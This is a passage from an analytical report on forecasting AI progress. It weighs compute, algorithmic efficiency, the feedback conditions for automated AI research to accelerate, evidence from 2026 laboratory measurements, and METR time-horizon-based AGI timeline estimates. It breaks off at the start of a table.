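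Real algorithms fall between the two formulas, since some of the gains in the MIT experiments did not depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues also reply to the pessimistic version by suggesting that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. A company whose compute grows fivefold a year has little reason to look for an algorithm that does well only on small runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers could look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

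The reply is plausible, but the record of small models gives it little support. Researchers usually try ideas on small models first, so they have had many chances to notice methods that help there. Yet Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements from 2012 to 2023, including better data, add up to less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Ho suspects that large gains at fixed compute are hard to find, or somebody would have found them already, though he accepts that a huge number of capable AI researchers might succeed. Improvements that work at large scale would also be harder to find if compute stopped growing. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research at the University of Chicago which found that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to discover and confirm.

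### What current methods may lack

Many researchers doubt that enough effective compute would eventually produce AGI, which is an assumption behind using it to measure progress. Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that the standard method of training a Transformer on human data, fine-tuning it and then freezing its parameters will not reach human-level AGI without something more. Some of what is missing could be added to this method, and thousands of people are working on such additions. Other parts might require a new paradigm, such as a different kind of network or training method. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

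The most obvious missing ability is learning during use. People get better at a job by doing it, but a model's parameters stay the same however long it works. Like Millidge, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, sees evidence of the problem in how laboratories pay to teach models one skill after another. Patel argues that this would make no sense if a human-like learner were close, because it could pick up such skills at work. This argument goes too far, because a skill that earns money within months is worth teaching even if a better learner arrives in two years. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed discussed the same gap on Sequoia Capital's podcast, in the episode "Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again".

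AI systems in 2026 get surprisingly far without the ability to keep learning as they work. One of them converted a 500,000-line program, a task that would have taught a human engineer a great deal. A model can write notes and tools and return to them later, which some researchers count as a form of continual learning. This is evidently enough for a long project in which software tests catch mistakes, but it may not be enough for the second year of an ordinary job, when much of an employee's value lies in knowing things that nobody has written down.

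Long memory looks more like an engineering problem, because the advances so far have not required a new paradigm. A standard Transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Developers have found several ways to fit much longer texts into a chip's memory, which Byrnes considers very important but cannot quantify. Newer designs such as Mamba avoid the quadrupling, and retrieval systems let a model look things up in an outside store.

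Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, has a weaker record. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that it has improved much in recent years and thinks developers have mainly widened and improved the training data. When Ho and his co-authors split past progress into better use of data and better use of parameters, most of it seemed to come from better use of data. That could reflect better algorithms or, as Patel thinks, better training data, since a model trained on better text needs less of it. Small changes to the fitting procedure also sometimes reversed the result. The mathematical results of 2026 do not settle whether data efficiency has improved, because a model can practise on an almost unlimited supply of mathematical problems.

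A deeper objection comes from Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind report, who argues that computation alone cannot discover new concepts, because that takes an agent that experiences the physical world and turns it into symbols. Today's models take concepts such as force and causality from human writing. Genewein and colleagues call the possible limit an "abstraction barrier". They think it highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian science, could work its way to general relativity.

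AI results from 2026 refute a cruder version of this objection, that AI can only repeat what people already know. AI systems proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. They also produced a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. But people had posed both problems using human-invented concepts, so the abstraction barrier could still exist. It would probably matter less for AGI than it sounds, because very few people ever introduce a concept as important as force, and a system that never did so could still perform nearly all the cognitive work in the economy. Genewein and colleagues add that large groups of such systems might still outperform human organisations.

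If AGI is defined as covering only cognitive work, it does not include physical skill. Physical skill would still become a bottleneck if new concepts had to come from experiments, because AI could then learn no faster than chemicals react or organisms grow.

Genewein and colleagues list other weaknesses that might be fundamental, including invented facts, poor judgement under uncertainty and vulnerability to hijacking by hidden instructions. All have become less severe in newer models without a change of paradigm. This is the best reason to expect that additions to the current paradigm will be enough, although these weaknesses could keep shrinking for years without ever disappearing.

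### Why a missing idea is so hard to forecast

Researchers cannot predict when they will have a new idea as reliably as a company can predict when a power station will open. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance each year of finding the one idea that AGI still needs. They will more likely than not find it within seven years, but there is a 35 per cent chance that they will need more than ten. After five years without success, the expected wait would be as long as it was at the start, whereas five years of work on a power station would bring its opening closer. If AGI needs three such ideas and researchers look for all of them at once, the median wait rises from about seven years to fifteen. Nobody knows how many ideas are missing or what the yearly chance is, and the chance may be rising as AI takes on more of the research.

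A discovery could also have a sudden effect. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers alone accounts for 72 per cent of the gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Chips would also keep accumulating during the search for a new idea, so a longer search would lead to a larger jump. Under the formula C = min(A,T)·T, if A is stuck at 10 while compute (T) grows to 1,000, ability is 10,000. An idea that raised A to 1,000 would then multiply ability by a hundred with no new chips.

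Byrnes expects an even more abrupt change. He thinks a new paradigm will replace language models, and that it will need very little compute and no large collection of human data. Researchers could then test changes quickly and reach superintelligence soon after the first success. He bases this partly on his view that people who tried something new in machine learning have soon come close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allowed. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the rule for balancing training text and parameters, improvements to the learning algorithm itself have increased efficiency only about tenfold since 2018.

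The MIT experiments suggest that progress could be slower. The Transformer's advantage was modest in small tests, so researchers might discard a similar idea, or need years of growing compute to get its full benefit. A forecaster who expects a breakthrough that needs little compute is assuming that the next paradigm, unlike the Transformer, will have a large advantage at small scale.

Once an idea works, rivals can copy it much faster than they can build a chip factory. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model, using less training compute and possibly helped by distillation. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that leading companies can keep their methods secret, and that some methods work only with a company's own combination of models and hardware. If a company kept the missing idea secret, outside forecasters would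 keep extrapolating the old trend until the company released a product that broke the trend.

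## Limits on AI that does AI research

AI systems already help find better algorithms. If better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds still better algorithms, progress could speed up even without more chips, researchers or other outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Automating AI research would not guarantee an "intelligence explosion." The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that one would unquestionably follow from an ultraintelligent machine, because it could design even better machines. But discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones. If each improvement raises the difficulty of finding the next one by more than it raises the AI's ability to find it, even fully automated research slows down.

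### The condition for acceleration

Suppose a laboratory's algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. Its AI becomes more capable, the more capable AI gets more research done, and the extra research improves the algorithms again. If this second improvement is larger than 1 per cent, the third will be larger still and progress accelerates. If it is smaller, the effect dies away. Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of the loop as a product of three terms:

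$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, $g_A$, divided by the growth rate of research effort, $g_R$. Research effort combines researchers, experiments and AI labour. The ratio already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If algorithms improved at a steady rate while effort tripled every year, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty.

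The second term, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1 per cent. The third, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The condition leaves out the extra chips that a more successful company or a richer economy could buy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this feedback loop to the model.

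Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return to research 1. They measure capability as the exponential of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. On that measure the third term is about 6.5, which means that tenfold more effective compute adds about 15 points to the index.

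The second term is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At that time studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In an Anthropic survey published in April 2026, engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point, so the product is

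$$1 \times 0.09 \times 6.5 \approx 0.6$$

This is below 1, so the loop is too weak to accelerate by itself. Each point would have to add about 15 per cent to research effort to reach the threshold.

Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, which raises research effort by nearly 50 per cent. But with a return to research of 1, effort has to double for efficiency to double again in the same time. Progress therefore slows unless additional people and chips make up the difference.

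### How firm is the 0.6?

A higher estimate of algorithmic progress can reverse the result. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and nothing else changes, the return to research rises from 1 to ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the product rises to about 1.2. The product passes 1 when algorithms improve about 7-fold a year, well inside Ho's range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

However, research effort has probably sped up too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort also grew tenfold a year, the return to research would fall back to 1 and the product to 0.6.

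The fourfold gain in productivity is just as doubtful, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. It also applies only to human labour, while research needs compute as well. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) reports that OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which makes labour about 41 per cent of the cost. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, four times as much labour raises research effort by a factor of only 1.8.

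The error could also be in the other direction, because the 9 per cent is an average. Early coding agents helped little, so most of the gain may have come with the latest models. The table shows the product under each of these assumptions.

| Assumed gain from AI over 16 index points | Algorithms improve 3× a year | Algorithms improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort up 4×, spread evenly | 0.6 | 1.2 |
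| Research effort up 2×, spread evenly | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Labour alone up 4×, at 41% of cost | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Research effort up 4×, all in the last 8 points | 1.1 | 2.4 |

The plausible values lie on both sides of 1, so the calibration can't rule out that acceleration has begun. It is more useful for showing which measurements would settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how much compute their recent models took to train and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour.

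The third term may also be too high, because 6.5 measures how capability responds to compute rather than to better algorithms. If many algorithmic gains appear only at larger scale, better algorithms will raise capability by less than this when compute is fixed.

Even if the product is above 1, it may not stay there. AI is likely to improve some parts of training faster than others, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to cause "growth spurts". Suppose training has two stages that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that stage's compute to almost nothing would nearly double overall efficiency. The other stage would then use nearly all the compute, so further work on the first would barely improve efficiency.

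### Experiments need compute

The main objection to a software-only acceleration is that researchers have to train models to test their ideas, and that takes chips. A laboratory that added a million AI researchers but no additional chips would soon have far more ideas than it could test.

The ceiling formula for complements quantifies this objection by giving the fastest pace that research could reach, relative to its present pace, if labour were unlimited and compute stayed fixed. The calculation takes labour as 41 per cent of research cost. Ho and Whitfill also give an adjusted estimate of about 25 per cent, which counts only research staff but includes their equity in the company and a broader range of research spending.

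| σ between labour and compute | Fastest pace, labour 41% of cost | Fastest pace, labour 25% of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7× | 1.3× |
| 0.7 | 3.4× | 2.0× |
| 0.9 | 119× | 13× |

If σ is 0.5, unlimited AI labour would help research less than doubling all of a laboratory's resources. If σ is 0.9, it could produce in a year what now takes decades, at least until ideas became much harder to find. Economists have estimated a σ of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, but nobody knows whether the value for research laboratories is similar.

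Fixed compute can weaken the feedback loop even if it puts no ceiling on research. Ho and Whitfill estimate the return to research from OpenAI's growth in spending, staff and algorithmic efficiency, and get about 0.96. The return must exceed 1 for the loop to accelerate. If AI replaced every researcher, doubling algorithmic efficiency would double the number of AI researchers on the same chips. But if labour is a third of the input and σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 1, doubling labour raises research effort by only 26 per cent. That cuts the return to about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill got higher returns when they counted published papers instead, but dividing those by three also puts them below 1.

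That calculation treats AI progress as an increase in the number of researchers. If AI also gets better at research, each copy contributes more, which strengthens the feedback loop. Ho and Whitfill note that there is very little data on how many average researchers it takes to match the output of an excellent one.

### Four laboratories and two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ inside AI companies. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with the longest series running from 2014 to 2024. For each company and year, they compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. The more strongly the first ratio rises with the second, the higher σ is.

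As compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, the companies bought so much more of it that it took up a growing share of their research budgets. Companies do this when the two inputs are substitutes, and the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2.58.

But a fixed amount of compute allows fewer useful experiments as models grow, so Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with a different input, the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. Since training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, each of these experiments became more expensive relative to staff. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that they had no good alternative. With this input, the estimate is −0.10, or effectively zero.

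The gap between the two estimates is larger than random error can explain. Allowing for uncertainty in the data, a rough 95 per cent interval is about 1.3 to 3.9 for the first estimate and no higher than about 0.7 for the second. The disagreement is about whether research needs experiments near the size of the largest models.

The data are too weak to decide between the two analyses. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. An error in that figure would matter little if the true ratio had been constant. But assuming a constant ratio also means assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and the second analysis tries to estimate the effect of that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The headcounts also include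 sales and office staff as well as researchers, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

The two values lead to different conditions for an explosion. If labour and compute are substitutes, feedback from AI labour can overcome the growing difficulty of research. If they are complements, additional AI labour soon stops helping. Research would then accelerate only if discoveries made later ones so much easier that even a fixed human team would keep speeding up, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

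### Ways around the compute limit

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives the fullest reply to the compute objection. It argues that economists' estimates of σ come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around an abundant input. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

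Davidson also replies that researchers need experiments, and compute is only the means of running them. Algorithms that are twice as efficient allow twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the largest scale matter. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's stock of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

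This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection, that every useful discovery needs a near-frontier test. It is weaker evidence about a future with fixed compute, because total experimental compute grew throughout that decade, and Josephson's account of the Chicago research suggests that the most valuable improvements take the most compute to confirm.

Davidson also estimates σ from the maximum speed-up it implies. He thinks it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up algorithmic progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. They could stop failing experiments early, learn more from small ones and improve every part of the software. He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

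That range depends on his assumption that labour has half the weight in research. With σ at 0.83, the maximum speed is 32 times the present pace under his assumption, but 14 times if labour is 41 per cent of the cost and 4 times if it is 25 per cent. At either of the lower shares, σ must be closer to 1 than he puts it to support his judgement about the maximum speed, or the maximum must be lower to fit his range for σ.

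Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. He expects compute to matter mainly in the later stages, after AI labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. With OpenAI's cost shares, a thousandfold increase in labour would speed research up about 6-fold at σ = 0.83 and 17-fold at σ = 1, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute.

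### Testing the objection directly

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data and should run experiments. A laboratory could give teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much algorithmic progress each makes. It could also develop methods on small models and check how many still work on large ones. If most do, researchers need less compute than the objection assumes.

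A convincing version of the second test ends with a frontier-scale training run, which only a few companies could afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap substitute, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Under the σ = 1 model with labour at 41 per cent, doubling staff alone would give 1.3 times as much research effort, and doubling compute alone would give 1.5 times as much. Managers' guesses could be wrong, but they would be about AI research rather than manufacturing.

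### Research that cannot happen all at once

Even with unlimited compute, the time experiments take to run would limit AI research. Suppose a project needs ten experiments, each of which takes a week and depends on the result of the one before. If people spend two weeks thinking and coding between experiments, the project takes about 30 weeks. AI researchers that think and code instantly would cut this to ten weeks, but adding more of them would not shorten it further.

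Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, calls the ability to divide up, coordinate and recombine research "parallelization technology". Standard models assume that a company can always speed up progress by adding researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell instead limits how many researchers can work usefully at once. This limit rises as parallelization technology improves. If it rises as fast as the AI workforce grows, research accelerates as the standard models predict. If it rises more slowly, research accelerates less, or automation raises the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising.

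AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

An experiment on NanoGPT, a small language model, shows how spending more on AI agents can stop producing research gains. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared how much people and AI agents sped up the model's training per dollar. Human contributors cost about $2,500 in labour for each 1 per cent of speed gained. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents had apparently found the easy improvements and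 could not find the harder ones.

The result comes mainly from one run of one agent system on a problem that many people had already worked on. Trammell proposes giving the same kind of problem to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed time. This would show how many agents can work on a problem before they start duplicating each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

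Training the next model also takes time, often months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that developers could use better algorithms to shorten training runs. With twice the efficiency, a developer can train an equally capable model in half the time or a more capable one in the same time, so part of each gain would go to speed instead of capability.

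### Human judgement and review

AI agents also depend on people to choose problems and check results. Researchers often call the ability to choose well "research taste", and it matters more when compute is scarce. If better choices raise the share of experiments that succeed from one in 20 to one in 10, the same chips produce twice as many discoveries. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how the speed of AI progress would change if all their colleagues were as good as the best one instead of average. Their median answer was that progress would be six times as fast.

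Human judgement could therefore strongly limit automated research, while AI with good judgement could loosen the limit from compute. If choosing and checking take a fifth of researchers' time and AI does everything else instantly, each researcher could get five times as much done. But with labour at 41 per cent of cost and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, research as a whole would go only 1.9 times as fast.

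The evidence on AI's research taste is encouraging but easy to overinterpret. Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in an Anthropic test, but the models saw each session as it stood just before the researcher took a wrong turn, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. It is much easier to beat researchers at those moments than at ordinary ones. The improvement over the 2025 models is more informative because those models faced a similar test.

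Anthropic acknowledges that Claude has not yet shown that it can pick the problems that matter most. This is a different task from choosing the next step within a project.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the constraint that appeared once Claude was writing most of the code. If reviewing a change takes an eighth as long as writing it by hand, an engineer whose agents produce eight times as much code as the engineer used to write will spend all of that former writing time on review. A company can have AI review the code, but it then depends on AI to notice AI's mistakes.

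### What the laboratories measured in 2026

The evidence from 2026 is less impressive when it measures something closer to overall AI progress. AI does very well on separate research tasks. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation, and are improving on tasks that are hard to score. These tests measure how well models do tasks that someone else chose, so they provide little evidence about research taste or the supply of experiments.

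*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it does not measure how much faster the work goes. If the 26 per cent took no human time and the rest went on as before, the same staff could do 1.35 times as much work. AI also helps people with the remaining work, so the gain in labour is probably larger.

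In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. By the third quarter the increase had passed 45-fold, Infobae reported from a company filing. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the 8-fold figure to estimate how much coding agents raise a researcher's total output, and found more than a twofold gain in every model he tried. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Research plainly did not speed up nearly as much as code output, so the amount of code is becoming a less useful measure of research speed.

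In August, Anthropic judged that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Three months later, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR had interviewed staff and analysed about 11 weeks of internal data, and credited much of the speed-up to AI.

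The two findings are compatible. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared this year with last year, when Anthropic also had fewer chips and less money. METR's estimate is the best outside evidence so far, but readers cannot check most of it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

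The pace of progress could double while the loop is still below its threshold. When outside inputs keep growing, a loop with a product p below 1 eventually multiplies the growth they cause by 1/(1 − p). With p at 0.5, algorithms improve twice as fast as they would without feedback, but progress settles at that rate rather than accelerating further. At the calibrated value of 0.6, the factor is 2.5. One year of faster progress is therefore consistent with a loop on either side of the threshold. Only further speed-ups without matching growth in staff and compute would show that p had passed 1.

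Estimates of how labour gains turn into overall progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers working five times as fast would double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the labour gain it had observed, or about a 40-fold gain. With labour at 41 per cent of cost, the first guess corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) of almost exactly 1, and the second to about 0.6. The disagreement about how much Claude helps is thus largely a disagreement about how easily labour can substitute for compute.

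Google DeepMind's statements about how much AI speeds up its own research seem to conflict. In October 2026 the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. An internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed an above-trend result from its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that AI that helps to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

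Kavukcuoglu may have been describing a change since October, or speaking more loosely in an interview than the company does in a report. Both statements could also be true of the same period, because the index measures how fast capability grew and he was explaining why it grew. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could contribute a great deal and still only keep progress at its old pace.

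## How forecasts of AGI dates depend on the scarce input

To predict when AGI will arrive, a forecaster has to assume how much effective compute it requires, how fast effective compute will grow, and how much AI will speed up that growth in the meantime. Tom Davidson built an influential early model of this kind in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. His central guess was that training AGI with 2022 algorithms would take about 10³⁶ FLOP, roughly 50 billion times the compute used for GPT-4.

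If effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, it reaches the amount Davidson guessed AGI would need about ten years after GPT-4's release in 2023, which puts AGI in 2033. If spending stops growing and the factor falls to 4.5, AGI arrives in 2039. The guess about the requirement matters just as much. If AGI needs a thousand times less compute than Davidson guessed, it arrives 2.9 years sooner in the fast case and 4.6 years sooner in the slow one. Davidson's own uncertainty about the requirement spanned many orders of magnitude.

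The model also includes feedback from partial automation. Davidson guessed that AI able to do a fifth of all cognitive tasks would need a ten-thousandth of the effective compute of AI able to do all of them. If effective compute grew 11.25-fold a year, closing that gap would take 3.8 years. But the less capable AI does some of the research, and its earnings attract more investment, so growth speeds up before AGI arrives. Davidson's median estimate for closing the gap was about three years.

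Later forecasters tried to replace the guess about what AGI requires with something they could measure. The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, first used METR's time horizons. Its model estimates how much effective compute is needed for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

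Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that extrapolating time horizons has huge weaknesses. Nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. By August they preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. They estimate how long uplift minus 1 takes to double, so an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2 after one doubling, 3 after two and 5 after three.

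### If compute slows down

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker made compute the scarce input in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is experimental compute. The constant β measures how much harder ideas become to find, and λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up research. After a while, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, the time horizon grows at the rate

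$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

where γ is the percentage by which 1 per cent more effective compute lengthens the horizon. With γ at 0.45 and λ/β at 0.95, 1 per cent more compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.9 per cent. Roughly half of that comes from larger training runs and half from the better algorithms that extra experiments produce. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon.

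Whitfill and his co-authors based their projection of future compute on OpenAI's spending projection, reported in 2025, which follows the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. They compared the result with a simple extrapolation in which horizons keep doubling every seven months.

| Length of task | Success rate | Delay from the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | about 2 years |
| One month | 50% | about 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
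| One month | 80% | 7 years |
| One week, with diminishing returns to compute | 50% | 7 years |

A working month is about four working weeks, so going from week-long to month-long tasks takes two doublings of task length. Those two doublings add about two years of delay, so each doubling during the slowdown takes about a year longer than the usual seven months. Requiring higher reliability adds to the delay because AI reaches 80 per cent success on tasks of a given length later than it reaches 50 per cent, so more of the progress has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

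In the last row, each increase in compute helps less than the one before. Diminishing returns are a serious possibility because the evidence for constant returns comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and the fit levels off slightly among the largest models.

The main forecast also rules out self-sustaining acceleration, because compute is the model's only input to research. Adding human researchers as an input hardly changes the forecast, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45 per cent, rather than 50. But that calculation assumes the research staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Progress at a laboratory with a rapidly growing workforce of AI researchers could differ much more from the forecast, if those researchers can make advances without many more chips.

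### Horizons in November 2026

Horizons have since grown much faster than the old trend of doubling every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. Public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so the old trend would have given about seven hours by November 2026.

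At the new pace, AI would complete half of week-long tasks by early 2027 and half of month-long tasks by about September 2027. Both dates fall before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection, so the slowdown would delay only more distant goals. Without it, the horizon would be about two working months at the end of 2027 and would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, in the autumn of 2028. If doublings took three times as long from the start of 2028, the working-year date would be about a year and a half later.

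The faster trend also counts against the idea that compute alone sets the pace. Under the proportional rule, horizons could grow twice as fast only if compute did too, rising about 15-fold a year instead of fourfold. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. One explanation is that companies were moving compute into reinforcement learning, which could grow quickly while it was still a small part of the budget. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share. By November, horizons were still growing tenfold a year. AI's help with research may also have contributed to the faster trend.

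The growth rate of METR's time horizon is easier to measure than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by about four months.

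Long tasks are the hardest to calibrate. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. This uncertainty can mislead even people close to the data. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year already looked much too low in March, when one model had reached about 12 hours. But the November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

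A steady doubling time also does not mean that ability grows steadily. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

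The larger doubt is whether success on checkable tasks carries over to other work. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This kind of judgement could be the scarce input in AI research long after AI can handle month-long programming tasks.

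Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-world horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as the benchmark horizons do, they would trail by about a year and a half. Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the lag could become much longer.

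### The forecast for 2027

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, whose previous forecast was the earliest in the group, had given a 50 per cent chance of this happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would come close to or exceed AGI as defined in this report.

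The main new evidence was METR's report that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with about 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. On a logarithmic scale, that makes AI's contribution a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

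| Method | Date |
|---|---|
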